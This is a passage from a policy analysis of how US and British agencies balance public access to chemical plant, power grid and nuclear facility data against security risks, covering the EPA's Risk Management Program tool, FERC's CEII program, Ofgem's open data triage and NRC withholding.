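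EPA gave security as its reason for that reversal. In a statement on the 2019 rule, it cited a warning from its consultation with other agencies, including the Justice and Homeland Security departments, that anonymous access "could assist terrorists in selecting targets". EPA also relied on the Justice Department's 2000 report, but it stretched the department's argument. The department had assessed the off-site consequence analyses, which the 2017 rule did not release. EPA now said that gathering other facts that were already public could give "a more comprehensive picture of the vulnerabilities of a facility". That may be true of some facts, but EPA did not show which ones, and its reasoning would let an official withhold almost any useful summary of public records.

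In March 2024 the Biden administration reinstated the duty in a narrower form. Facilities had to answer requests only from people who lived, worked or spent significant time within six miles, a distance that covers 90 percent of the worst-case zones for toxic releases. They also had to keep, for five years, a record of who had asked. These conditions were a mild form of gating. On its own initiative, the EPA gave the public much broader access by opening the Public Data Tool, a website where anyone could search most of the contents of the plans and see the facilities on a map. The off-site consequence analyses stayed in the reading rooms.

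The Justice and Homeland Security departments objected before the 2024 rule came out, and the Heritage Foundation complained in its comment that the EPA largely dismissed their objections. Industry objected too. In its account of the comments, the EPA cites 25 that raised the danger of terrorist or cyber attacks and 19 that raised cost or burden. Others said that the duty duplicated the 1986 law, that nothing justified the six-mile figure, or that the EPA had no evidence the disclosures would work. Some trade associations supported the rule, as did unions, city governments and state attorneys general.

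On January 30, 2025, ten days after President Trump returned to office, the Agricultural Retailers Association and other trade groups wrote to Lee Zeldin, the new head of the EPA, asking him to remove the tool immediately. The agency took it offline in April. Earthjustice says the agency did not consider public input or the effect on safety.

| Period | Off-site consequence analyses | Other contents of the plans |
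|---|---|---|
| 2001 to early 2024 | Reading rooms, on paper | Reading rooms, officials with access, records requests |
| March 2024 to April 2025 | Reading rooms, on paper | Public website with a map and open search |
| Since April 2025 | Reading rooms, on paper | Reading rooms, officials with access, records requests |
| Under the 2026 proposal | Reading rooms, on paper | Public website with fewer details, no map, and search by county or facility name |

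Removing the website did not make its contents secret, because the Freedom of Information Act still applied to them. Earthjustice based its accident statistics on a version of the entire database, minus the off-site analyses, that the EPA released under the act in April 2026, a year after it had closed the website. A national organization with lawyers and data analysts, or anyone else willing to work with a raw database, could therefore still study every plant in the country, but residents had lost the easy way to look up a plant near them. The closure hindered those residents more than well-prepared attackers, which is nearly the opposite of what a measure against such attackers should do.

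Chernila and Pacenza say the missing website left neighbors and first responders without essential information during the March 2026 explosion at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The complaint is stronger for the neighbors than for the responders, because facilities must coordinate their emergency plans with local responders, and the EPA shares plan data with state and local officials whether or not the website is running.

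### The proposal of February 24, 2026

The EPA now proposes to restore the tool in a reduced form and write it into the regulations. The tool would replace the companies' duty to answer residents' requests for hazard information. For each facility, it would show the names of the regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, the accident history, emergency response information and the dates of scheduled exercises. It would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name. The EPA would also drop the duty to provide information in languages other than English.

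This would give the public more than it has had since April 2025. Chernila and Pacenza instead compare it with the 2024 website and object that the EPA has presented a cut as an expansion. They also note that the agency asked the public to comment on changes to a tool that nobody could open.

The two restrictions on searching are a form of coarsening, but a poor one. EPA says a county search would let residents discover facilities they did not know about and would be enough for everyone within six miles. But a family near a county line could search its own county and miss a plant a mile away in the next one, which a map would have shown. Searching county by county would also slow down a person far more than a computer program, unless EPA limited automated use, which it has not proposed. Omitting a sensitive detail protects it from both people and software.

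The list of contents names the chemicals but omits two sensitive details, their quantities and the off-site consequence analyses. Omitting these probably does more for security than omitting the map.

The agency would remove the map to "balance" security concerns, though it writes that it is "not aware of any new data" linking the release of such information to more crime or intentional releases. It adds that another of its programs, the Toxics Release Inventory, has published data on facilities and chemicals without increasing security risks. The same proposal seeks to repeal safety duties for which the agency has no specific data showing that they reduce accidents. If the agency had also required specific data to justify security restrictions, it would have kept the map.

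Cost matters less than the debate suggests. The EPA estimates that ending the disclosure duties would save companies about $12.7 million a year, roughly 5 percent of the savings from the whole proposal. Chernila and Pacenza divide a nearly identical estimate among all the facilities and get $1,112 each. That figure is an average, and Heritage points out in its comment that some facilities have five or fewer employees, for whom translating documents on request would be a real burden. But moving disclosure to a government website removes that burden whether or not the website has a map.

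The EPA asked for views on two alternatives: running the reduced tool without a regulation requiring it to, or closing the tool permanently. It warned that closure might deprive communities and responders of critical information. Closure might also violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people have requested three or more times. The Heritage Foundation comment disputes this, calculating that the duty would not extend to all of the roughly 12,000 facilities until the agency had received 36,000 requests. That calculation assumes each request concerns one facility, but people can and do request the whole database.

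The EPA does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December. In its August note *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected one before the end of the year. In late October, OMB's *View Rule*, the entry in the government's rulemaking agenda, still listed the plan as a proposal. Until the EPA issues a final rule, the website stays down, even though the 2024 rule has not been repealed.

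### Whether AI makes a central database more dangerous

The most forceful opponents of the reduced tool want less disclosure. In *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk*, a July article based on their earlier comment, Bean and Kolodny (2026) support relieving companies of the duty to disclose but object to a single federal database. They point out that the Justice Department issued its warning before artificial intelligence and large-scale data scraping. They argue that the EPA would give a hostile intelligence service, for free, a list it would otherwise have to spend time and resources assembling.

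When each facility disclosed its own information, an adversary had to visit thousands of sources and match them by hand. In their comment, Bean and Kolodny call that effort "a meaningful, if imperfect, security feature" and say AI tools "dramatically lower the technical barrier" to getting useful intelligence out of a consolidated database.

This argument is weakened because AI also makes scattered sources easier to use, probably by a larger margin, since a tidy database was always fairly easy to search. To the extent that it does, the difference between one federal website and many local sources shrinks. This reasoning alone favors restricting particular details over scattering them, though a later section covers what attackers have actually gained from AI tools.

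Bean and Kolodny's recommendations are consistent with that. They would publish the names of the chemicals, contact details for local emergency planners, and basic advice on sheltering and evacuation. They would withhold safety data sheets, accident histories and exercise dates. Because this proposal restricts the content itself, it would limit what an AI agent could find on the website however well it searched. The proposal is less persuasive for safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards, because manufacturers make them available for most common chemicals.

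They also overstate what the EPA wants to publish. Their comment says a single query would return off-site consequence analyses for thousands of facilities, and the article says the database would include population exposure. Neither is on the EPA's list. The Justice Department's case was based on those figures, which would have let an attacker rank plants by the number of people at risk. Without them, the website would still help a reader find facilities with past accidents, but it would be much less useful for working out where an attack would do the most harm.

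The comment is more convincing when it challenges the evidence for safety. In the 2024 rulemaking, the EPA had cited a 2021 study of intentional acts against chemical facilities. The researchers documented 84 incidents and found no terrorist event in the process industries in North America after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. Bean and Kolodny reply that such a database omits foiled plots, like the two that the Justice Department mentioned, and whatever the security services know but have not disclosed. They add that Congress let the main federal program for chemical plant security lapse in July 2023, so roughly 9,000 names a month are no longer checked against terrorist watch lists.

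Their recent examples support their case less. They cite the 2021 ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to halt its operations for six days, Iranian intrusions at water plants, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain footholds in American infrastructure. These show that capable enemies are interested in infrastructure, but the authors do not claim that any of the attackers used chemical accident data, and they acknowledge that none of the attacks caused a chemical release.

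Bean and Kolodny also argue that Congress never intended the program to inform the public and that the relevant provisions do not mention doing so. This is wrong, because the clause they cite for the duty to register the plans with the EPA also says that the plans "shall be available to the public".

Chernila and Pacenza argue that the EPA has never substantiated the security claim. They call the 2000 report outdated and note that the EPA's own proposal undercuts it. They write that a release cannot be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists and yet "not catastrophic enough that people need to know about it". This is a fair reply to anyone who would withhold the information from residents, but it doesn't settle what to publish, because a severe hazard gives both neighbors and attackers more reason to want it. Chernila and Pacenza also ask the EPA to restore the full tool or provide "irrefutable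 evidence" that doing so would put more people at risk than it would help. Attacks are rare and plots are secret, so no agency could meet that standard, even if restoring the tool would do more harm than good.

The groups that wrote with Earthjustice go further and want the map, the open search and every part of the plans except the off-site analyses. They describe people in Superior, Wisconsin, and Philadelphia who learned only during an evacuation or a near-disaster that they lived in a worst-case zone. The EPA estimated in 2016 that about 177 million Americans, more than half the population, lived in at least one such zone. The estimate relies on circles drawn as described above, so it counts many people whose risk is slight.

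### Known accidents and feared attacks

The harm from accidents is well documented. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* draws on the companies' own reports to the EPA for these totals, which cover 2004 to 2025:

| Harm at facilities in the program | Total over 22 years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 113 | 5 |
| People injured or seeking medical treatment | 20,150 | 916 |
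| People who evacuated or sheltered in place | 764,019 | 34,728 |
| Property damage | $6.74 billion | $306 million |

Most of the injuries in the longer record occurred in a single decade. Inspectioneering's *EPA Amends Its Risk Management Program for Chemical Facilities* (2016) cites EPA figures of nearly 60 deaths and some 17,000 people injured or seeking treatment over the preceding ten years.

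The EPA and Earthjustice disagree about the trend. The EPA counted 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, and infers that many facilities already had successful prevention programs. Earthjustice objects that the count misses accidents that companies reported later. *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026) reports that releases that hurt or killed people have risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. This does not necessarily conflict with the EPA's count, because the total number of accidents can fall while the number of harmful ones rises.

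By contrast, the public record contains no terrorist attack on a North American chemical plant in about four decades. That doesn't prove the risk is negligible. If such attacks happened once every 13 years on average, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 40 years. Attacks at that rate would need to kill only about 70 people each to match the deaths from accidents, and the Justice Department was worried about much deadlier attacks.

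Comparing the totals is also the wrong way to decide about a website, because a website affects only a small part of either risk. If public access prevented one accident in a hundred, then on the averages above it would spare about 9 people an injury and about 350 an evacuation or an order to stay indoors every year, and it would save about one life every 20 years. If the website also led to one additional attack every 2,000 years that killed 100 people, that would cancel out the lives saved, though not the injuries and evacuations avoided. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim about the balance of lives in either direction.

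The benefit of disclosure is also uncertain. The EPA predicted in 2000 that disclosure would reduce accidents but didn't estimate by how much. Newer research cited by the EPA finds that people who receive information before an emergency know more and are readier to act. That is good evidence that residents would respond better to a chemical release, but it doesn't show that companies would have fewer releases.

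Each detail can be judged by how much it would help an attacker and how much it would help the public. The off-site consequence analyses are hard to replace with other sources and would help an attacker choose among thousands of plants. Residents need only the local analyses, so the arrangement of 2000 still makes sense for these documents, although more reading rooms would make it fairer. Accident histories and chemical names are very useful to neighbors, reporters and researchers. They are already available in bulk under the Freedom of Information Act and are little help in estimating how many people an attack could harm, so by RAND's filters they should be public. A map that shows residents which plants are near them adds little for an attacker who can already see the plants.

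## Gated power grid data in the United States and graded release in Britain

The US government protects its most sensitive chemical data by limiting how many plants a visitor can read about each month, but it protects energy data by limiting who can read them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, gas pipelines and many dams, runs the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) program. Most people who want a record from the program must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. In 2026 a group of grid operators and utilities asked FERC to extend these protections, citing AI as one reason. Britain's energy regulator instead expects energy companies to publish their data unless they can explain why they shouldn't.

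### How FERC built the gate

In October 2001, FERC removed documents likely to contain detailed specifications of energy facilities from its public files and online library. People then had to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which was poorly suited to controlling access. Exemptions usually allowed FERC to refuse, but if it released a document, it could not limit who received it or stop them from sharing it. The act also required FERC to treat a request from a landowner with a pipeline under her field the same as one from a stranger.

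FERC's solution was Order 630 (2003), which set up a separate procedure for people with a legitimate need. The order relied on FERC's general powers and on existing exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Milner* in 2011. Congress provided a firmer basis in December 2015 with the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, a transportation law that also dealt with grid security. The act exempts CEII from FOIA and bars state and local authorities from releasing it under their own disclosure laws. *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), known as Order 833, merged FERC's old "energy" category with the new "electric" one that Congress had created, under the name Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information.

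### What qualifies and who may ask

FERC's regulation, *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or planned infrastructure. The information must detail how energy is produced or moved, be potentially useful to someone planning an attack, be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and give more than a facility's general location. The electric category is broader and can include anything related to critical parts of the high-voltage grid, if FERC or the Energy Department designates it.

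FERC's definition of restricted information excludes general locations, so it mostly covers information used to plan an attack rather than to select a target. The definition resembles RAND's test of usefulness to an attacker but has no equivalent of RAND's test of uniqueness.

A company that files a document marks the parts it considers CEII, gives its reasons, and supplies a public version without those parts where practicable. FERC then withholds the marked parts from the public without first deciding whether the company is right. The program's head, the CEII Coordinator, can rule on the claim later, for example when somebody requests the document. As of 2016, FERC received more than 7,000 documents marked as CEII a year and about 200 requests for such material. Each request would have had to cover an average of 35 documents to reach them all, so most of the labels probably went unchallenged.

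Some people can get information more easily. Owners can get information about their own facilities, and federal employees sign a simple acknowledgement. Landowners on or near a project's route can get detailed route drawings without signing anything if they prove they own the land. Participants in a FERC case can ask the company directly for a document and sign a protective agreement. If nobody objects, the company must hand over the document within five business days.

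Everyone else has to explain why they need the information. For example, a professor who wants a utility's network model to study how failures spread must give the Coordinator her name and contact details, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a statement of need. She may also have to give her date and place of birth. The statement must explain what work depends on the data, why she can't do it without them, how long she will need them, and whether other information would serve the same purpose. The utility gets at least five business days to comment, and the Coordinator then weighs the professor's need against the sensitivity of the data. If the Coordinator refuses, she has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's general counsel, and after that she can go to court.

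FERC requires a professor who requests grid data to explain whether other information would meet her needs, but the utility never had to consider whether an attacker could use other information instead.

### What a recipient signs

FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement* limits the professor to using the data for the purpose she gave and discussing them only with people FERC has approved for the identical material. She must store the data securely, following standards such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and describe her safeguards within five business days if FERC asks. FERC can audit her, and she must report any breach within two business days. She must return or destroy the data within fifteen days of a written request. If she violates the agreement, she can face a criminal fine of up to $25,000 per day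 for each offense, civil penalties, or suspension of the right to appear before FERC.

The professor can still publish her conclusions. FERC decided in Order 833 that an analysis that uses CEII does not automatically become CEII, unless readers could work out the protected details from it. But she can't publish the data, so other researchers can't check her results unless they go through the same procedure.

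Journalists sign their own version of the non-disclosure agreement, under which they are "strongly encouraged" to consult FERC's lawyers before publishing a story that uses CEII. They too promise not to disclose the information to anyone without approval.

The general agreement doesn't mention AI, although its limit on who may have access seems to rule out uploading a CEII file to a chatbot run by an outside company. FERC has begun to ask how recipients will process the data. Its agreement for state employees, introduced in December 2025, requires recipients to certify whether they will use CEII for modeling or in similar software (FERC, 2025). This probably refers to grid simulations, but the question could easily cover AI tools.

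A designation lasts up to five years, after which FERC must either specifically renew it or let it lapse. Pipeline companies had asked FERC to protect their data for the whole life of a facility, but FERC refused because Congress had ruled out blanket designations. Even so, FERC keeps lapsed material closed until the Coordinator decides that it no longer needs protection. FERC has said that it reviews a designation when somebody requests the document, when its staff see a reason to remove the label, or when the company asks. If none of these happens, the document stays closed indefinitely, much as it would have under the protection the pipeline companies requested.

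### The disclosure of 2014

FERC designed these procedures mainly for outsiders who request documents, but the best-known disclosure of sensitive grid information in the United States came from inside the agency.

In early 2013, the chairman of FERC had staff study the grid's vulnerability to attack. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), staff worried that the results could help terrorists, but FERC began sharing some or all of them with companies and federal officials without checking whether they were classified. Staff said the chairman let them treat the study as CEII and require non-disclosure agreements. He told the inspectors that he hadn't known about the agreements, and that people had generally assumed the material was CEII although nobody had formally designated it. Details of the study appeared in the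 press in early 2014, after he had left office, and news reports attributed them to him. He denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the general nature of the weaknesses with at least one journalist.

The inspector general called FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had no training in the CEII guidelines, which didn't tell them how to handle sensitive documents that FERC itself had created. People who had left federal service or had never been in it also apparently faced no penalty for disclosing such information.

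The former chairman defended his handling of the study by saying that it drew on public sources. If he was right, FERC had itself produced a mosaic. The inspector general wrote that the study also used modeling by the industry and by FERC, so it isn't clear how much an outsider could have reproduced. The case complicates the advice to have someone in authority combine the records to see whether the result is dangerous. That is still the best way to find out, but it creates a new document that somebody has to protect and that may be more useful to an attacker than any of its sources.

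Classifying the study would have brought stronger penalties for disclosing it. Officials at FERC, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security were reluctant to do so because it would have kept the results from utility staff who could fix the problems. The inspector general replied that the government already had ways to give such staff security clearances. The Energy Department decided in August 2014 that the study was unclassified.

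Murkowski (2014) responded to the press reports in *Grid Security*, a speech to the Senate, calling one newspaper story "shocking" and suggesting that such a disclosure should be illegal if it was not already. The next year, Congress passed the FAST Act, which requires sanctions for FERC commissioners and staff who knowingly disclose CEII without authority. Staff can now lose their jobs or face prosecution, and FERC refers commissioners to the inspector general. People who leave the agency must certify that they are not unlawfully taking records with them, but this does little to stop a former official from disclosing a study's findings from memory. Trade associations argued that existing law let FERC penalize "any person" who broke its rules, but FERC chose not to spell out such penalties in the regulation.

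### Theft from a contractor

Outsiders can also steal the data from people who hold it legitimately. In October 2022, criminals used ransomware to attack Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that designs power projects across the United States. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack*, that they took data belonging to several utilities and that investigators then searched criminal websites for the stolen files. The theft exposed transmission data and model files, though the firm reportedly contained the breach. According to ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach*, a criminal later claimed to have taken engineering data on three utilities from another contractor and offered to sell it for 6.5 bitcoin, just under $600,000.

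An engineering firm can't design a power line without this kind of information, so no sensible rule would have refused it access. But every legitimate holder is another place the data can be stolen from. If 1,000 organizations hold similar grid data, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 63 percent. Security rules that halved every organization's risk would reduce that chance to 39 percent, but there would still be a theft about every two years on average.

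Gating works best against people who have no credentials and prefer to stay anonymous. It is much weaker against states or criminal groups that can break into a contractor's network, the adversaries utilities say they worry about most.

### The petition of June 2026

In their *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* of June 2, 2026, six grid operators and eight utilities asked FERC to strengthen the system. Grid operators run the transmission network across a region, usually without owning the lines. Two of the six grid operators are Canadian and signed only to show support, and seven of the eight utilities operate in New York.

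Their main complaint is that CEII rules cover only information that FERC holds or has given out. The rules don't cover what a grid operator sends to a neighboring operator, a wind developer or a consultant, even when the content is identical. Operators share a great deal of sensitive information this way before anyone files anything with FERC. Each region sets its own terms, and the weakest terms can undermine the rest, because a model of one region's power flows usually includes details of facilities in neighboring regions. Someone refused by a strict operator may be able to get the same data from a more lenient one.

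Much of the gating seems to happen outside FERC. In recent years, the New York grid operator alone has processed between 1,421 and 2,461 CEII requests a year, mostly from companies that want to connect new projects to the grid. That is seven to twelve times the number FERC reported for itself in 2016. The petitioners expect demand to grow as data centers, many built for AI, seek connections.

The petitioners predict that attacks will become more common and more sophisticated with the arrival of AI agents, and they cite reports of AI tools defeating strong cybersecurity. They also warn that disclosures which seem low-risk on their own "may compound" when someone applies advanced analysis to all of them together. This is the mosaic argument again, and they give no example of it. The incidents they describe, including the contractor theft and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, are break-ins,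 and none involves an attacker who pieced together information from separate disclosures.

Their proposals also deal mainly with break-ins. They want everyone who receives such data to sign a standard non-disclosure agreement with specific requirements for encryption, passwords and access. Recipients would have to attest that they follow these requirements, which FERC's current agreement does not make them do. This seems reasonable, since a promise to keep data secure does little to protect it if nobody checks.

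Other proposals would make access harder. The petitioners want requesters to justify their requests in more detail and to apply first to the grid operator or utility, with FERC acting more like an appeals body. This would add a stage for researchers and let a utility make the initial decision on a request from someone who may want to criticize it. FERC's Coordinator may sometimes decide wrongly, but has less at stake in the outcome.

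The petitioners acknowledge that universities need timely access for research that makes the grid safer and more efficient, and that excessive protections could become "harmful barriers to entry and innovation". They also point out that companies have a reason to avoid the CEII label even when it fits, because a "confidential" label gives a document nearly the same protection with milder penalties for mishandling it.

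FERC has turned down similar requests before. In 2016, two grid operators, ISO New England and Southwest Power Pool, asked it to let operators share CEII under their own FERC-approved rules. PJM, which runs the country's largest regional grid, opposed the idea, and FERC agreed with PJM that the industry's voluntary arrangements were sufficient. The two operators that made the 2016 request signed the 2026 petition, but PJM did not. In 2020, a group of grid planners in the eastern states told FERC that its request form was too lax. They argued that because technology had advanced, planning data that might not have been enough to help an attacker in the past could be enough now. FERC left the form unchanged. The 2026 petitioners ask for a conference or a formal inquiry before any rulemaking, so a new rule would take time even if FERC agreed with them.

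### Grids that do not exist

Gating hindered researchers long before the petition. Engineers who develop methods for running a grid need a network to test them on. They could sometimes get data on a real one under a non-disclosure agreement, but then nobody else could repeat the test. Many used small public test networks instead, including one that represents part of the Midwestern grid as it stood in 1962. A method that works on such a small, old network may fail on a modern grid with tens of thousands of connection points.

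In 2016, ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, started a program called GRID DATA to fund realistic grid models that anyone could use. One research group, which included the engineer Thomas Overbye, built fictional grids for real regions. The researchers used public population figures to place electricity demand and public data on power plants to place the supply. An algorithm then added fictional power lines to connect the two. The researchers adjusted each grid until it was statistically similar to real ones, for example in how many lines met at each point, and checked that power could flow through it without overloading any lines or equipment.

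Such a model is an extreme form of coarsening. It preserves the general character of a grid but discards every true detail about the lines, so researchers can publish it and compare their methods on it. For testing software, this may be better than gated access to the real data because everyone can use the same network.

Synthetic grids have repaired much of the damage to engineering research, but they don't replace public oversight of the real grid. Nobody can use one to find out whether a particular city depends too heavily on aging equipment, or whether a utility's case for an expensive new line is sound. The researchers also needed statistics from real grids to make the synthetic ones realistic, so somebody still had to have access to the real data.

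### The names of utilities that broke the rules

The public has most clearly lost oversight of the utilities' own security. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards for the grid under FERC's supervision, fines utilities that break mandatory rules on physical security and cybersecurity. For years the public could read notices of these penalties with the sensitive parts removed. In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed also publishing the violators' names.

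Thirteen months later, FERC and NERC staff reversed themselves. On September 23, 2020, they announced that NERC would request CEII treatment for every such filing and that FERC staff would designate the filings as CEII "in their entirety", according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020). The redacted notices would also stop. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Utility Dive that the decision was "a complete 180". S&P Global (2020) reported that the staff had reviewed comments on the earlier plan and concluded that the risk to the grid outweighed any benefit from transparency.

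The name of a utility that has failed to control access to its computers is valuable to an attacker if the utility hasn't yet fixed the problem. That is a good reason to delay publication, but a weak reason never to publish. Once the problem is fixed, an attacker would learn very little about it from the utility's name, the year and the size of the fine, but customers, investors and state regulators would learn a good deal about a utility that is fined repeatedly.

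Designating whole filings also fits poorly with FERC's own regulation, which requires companies and staff to separate CEII from other information wherever feasible. The five-year limit doesn't help much, because lapsed filings stay closed until the Coordinator decides otherwise. The first designations made under the new policy should have begun to lapse in the autumn of 2025. Some of the utilities that want researchers and developers to prove they follow security standards may have broken such standards themselves, and the public can't tell which ones while the filings are closed.

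### Ofgem's triage

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, requires the companies that run the gas and electricity networks to treat their data as "presumed open". The principle came from a government-backed task force in 2019. Ofgem put it into its *Data Best Practice Guidance*, which the companies' licenses have required them to follow since 2021.

A company that wants to withhold a dataset must first carry out what Ofgem calls an open data triage. It checks whether publishing the dataset would cause a specific problem, such as exposing personal information, weakening security, damaging commercial interests or harming consumers. If it finds no problem, it publishes the data for anyone to use. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest change that would solve the problem, such as removing a column, combining figures for several streets, or waiting until the data are older. It restricts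 access to a limited group, or keeps the data to itself, only if such changes are not enough. It must record its reasons before restricting the data or reducing their detail.

A network company might hold a table of half-hourly electricity use at every small transformer. The figures for a transformer serving three houses could reveal when one family is on holiday, but those for a transformer serving eighty reveal very little about anyone. A company following the guidance would publish the figures for transformers serving many houses unchanged and combine the figures for those serving only a few. It would have no grounds for withholding the whole table just because part of it is sensitive.

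Ofgem's steps follow much the same order as the Federal Geographic Data Committee's guidelines, but those guidelines were only advisory, whereas a British network company's license is at stake. Ofgem's rules also cover data that the government has never held. FERC's program mostly covers documents that companies submit to it, so the US public has no general claim to data that companies don't submit.

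Even with a presumption of openness, a dataset stays closed until the company holding it assesses it, and that company may have its own reasons for secrecy. A written record at least gives Ofgem or a dissatisfied researcher something specific to dispute. Like RAND's audit, the triage could also miss the mosaic problem.

### The map of buried pipes and cables

Britain restricts access to some infrastructure data, including the National Underground Asset Register, a digital map that combines the records of hundreds of organizations with underground pipes and cables in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government built it because workers dig about four million holes a year and hit a pipe or cable about 60,000 times, at an estimated cost of £2.4 billion. Before the register, a careful contractor had to request records from each owner separately and wait for the replies.

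Only people who plan or carry out excavations and the organizations that own the pipes and cables can use the register. This restriction makes sense even in a country that presumes data to be open, because the register deliberately combines information from many owners. A single map of water, gas, power and telephone lines could show where several services run side by side, while one company's map of its water mains may be fairly harmless. The restriction preserves most of the register's main benefit, fewer accidents, because the people who dig can still use the map. Researchers and local residents lose more, since they might have used it to study flooding or question a development.

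The three arrangements place the duty to give reasons on different people.

| | CEII at FERC | Ofgem's guidance | Underground register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Closed once a company marks it | Open | Closed to the public |
| Who must give reasons | The company when it marks a document, and most requesters when they want to see it | The company that wants to withhold or reduce data | The user, who must have an approved purpose |
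| Who decides | FERC's CEII Coordinator | The company, under Ofgem's supervision | The government, through the rules on access |
| What happens over time | Stays closed after five years unless the Coordinator opens it | The company must be able to justify any restriction | Stays restricted |

FERC's and Ofgem's rules both ask a company to justify secrecy, but FERC can leave the justification unexamined for years while the document stays closed. It is tested only when someone requests the document, and the requester has to prove a need for something they haven't seen. Britain's approach is better suited to ordinary network data, most of which would not meet RAND's criteria for restriction, and it still allows strict limits on access to a map that combines the data. Germany, by contrast, was proposing in 2026 to publish less about its grid.

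FERC could adopt part of Ofgem's approach without making sensitive files public by default. When a document's designation reaches five years, FERC could require the company to explain in writing why the document still needs protection, and release it if the company doesn't reply or the Coordinator finds the reasons inadequate. With more than 7,000 new filings a year, this would be a lot of work, but most of it would fall on the companies that asked for secrecy.

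## Nuclear, pipeline and dam records: what secrecy hid from the public

FERC's penalty files are still closed, so outsiders can't tell what the public is missing. They can learn more from records about nuclear sites, pipelines and dams. US agencies withdrew or restricted access to these records after September 11 and later reopened many of them, so outsiders could see what the agencies had withheld and look for any harm that followed.

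### Two closures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors and the factories that make nuclear fuel. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2004) wrote that it had shut its website on October 10, 2001 (press reports said October 11) because online descriptions and drawings of facilities could help a terrorist. After reviewing thousands of documents, the agency kept several kinds of records offline, including reactors' emergency plans, risk models and documents giving facilities' coordinates.

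RAND's filters give quite different results for these records. A reactor's risk model is useful for planning an attack and few outsiders could reproduce it, while the location of a power station is on any map. NRC staff had noticed that their website was not the only source of sensitive information. An internal handout from the 2001 review lists outside websites, including those of companies the agency regulated, with "more potentially sensitive information than our own site".

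In a second closure, on October 25, 2004, the NRC suspended public access to its entire online document library. Inquiries had alerted it to documents about research reactors and users of radioactive materials. It had no quick way to block only those documents, so it blocked everything and restored the library in stages. Convenient web access returned in February 2005, according to the NRC (2005).

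Licensing cases continued during the suspension, and members of the public who wanted to comment had to request each missing document individually. The NRC said it gave the nuclear industry no special access to the library, but companies still had their own files. Congress also had trouble finding out what was missing. Representative Edward Markey asked in November 2001 for a list of the withdrawn documents and the reasons for withdrawing them. In December 2004, the NRC sent him a list of general categories and said it regretted its "inadvertent failure" to send it sooner.

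### The uranium spill at Erwin

Another restriction, adopted in August 2004, had more serious consequences. That May, the Energy Department's Naval Reactors office had sent the NRC a classified letter about two factories that make fuel for Navy ships, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. The office wanted their files taken out of public view. In response, the NRC marked most information about the two factories "official use only". According to CBS News, it pulled more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and gave papers about the policy itself the same marking.

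Klein (2007), the NRC's chairman, explained the security case in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The factories handle highly enriched uranium, which poses a greater security risk than the low-enriched uranium in most commercial fuel, and the Navy office had given specific examples of how released information might be dangerous. Outsiders can't assess those examples because they are classified. Still, few materials would be more dangerous if stolen, and it is reasonable to keep secret how a factory stores and moves highly enriched uranium.

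The policy went much further, covering the government's own record of whether the factories were safe. On March 6, 2006, a solution of highly enriched uranium spilled at the Erwin plant. Nobody was hurt, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*. But uranium might have collected where it could have started a chain reaction, which can give nearby workers a lethal dose of radiation. The plant stayed closed for seven months.

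The NRC gave the state's radiation office its inspection report that June, and its resident inspector told the mayor of Erwin about the spill in the weeks after it happened, but residents heard nothing from the agency. In February 2007, the NRC issued an order setting out what the company had agreed to do to improve its safety culture. Anyone adversely affected by the order had 20 days to request a hearing, but no member of the public did. Wald (2007) reported in *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* that the NRC had stamped the whole document "official use only", including the notice of the right to request a hearing.

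The spill became public because the NRC must also report to Congress each year on the most serious events at the sites it regulates. Its April 2007 report, issued almost 14 months after the spill, listed three events for 2006, including the one at Erwin. The Associated Press revealed the secrecy policy in May. Members of the House committee then asked whether the NRC had known that the policy would effectively end the public's right to take part in licensing decisions about the Navy's work at the factories. Klein replied that the agency "did not explicitly address these issues" when it adopted the policy. The NRC had continued to announce some major licensing actions, such as the proposed renewal of the Lynchburg license, but not most license amendments or proposed enforcement actions.

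In July 2007, the NRC published the order and offered a new 20-day period for requesting a hearing. It received six requests. Press coverage probably prompted some of them, and reporters could hardly have covered the order before it was published. The NRC (2007) also stated that the order did not identify current security issues, which suggests that hiding it had done little for security.

On August 31, 2007, the Commission overturned the policy, under which the agency had withdrawn nearly everything about the factories. About 1,900 documents produced since the start of 2004 were not public then. The NRC (2007) told its staff to review the licensing actions, inspection reports, enforcement actions and event reports, remove the sensitive passages and release the rest. It expected the work to last until May 2008 and applied the same rule to future documents.

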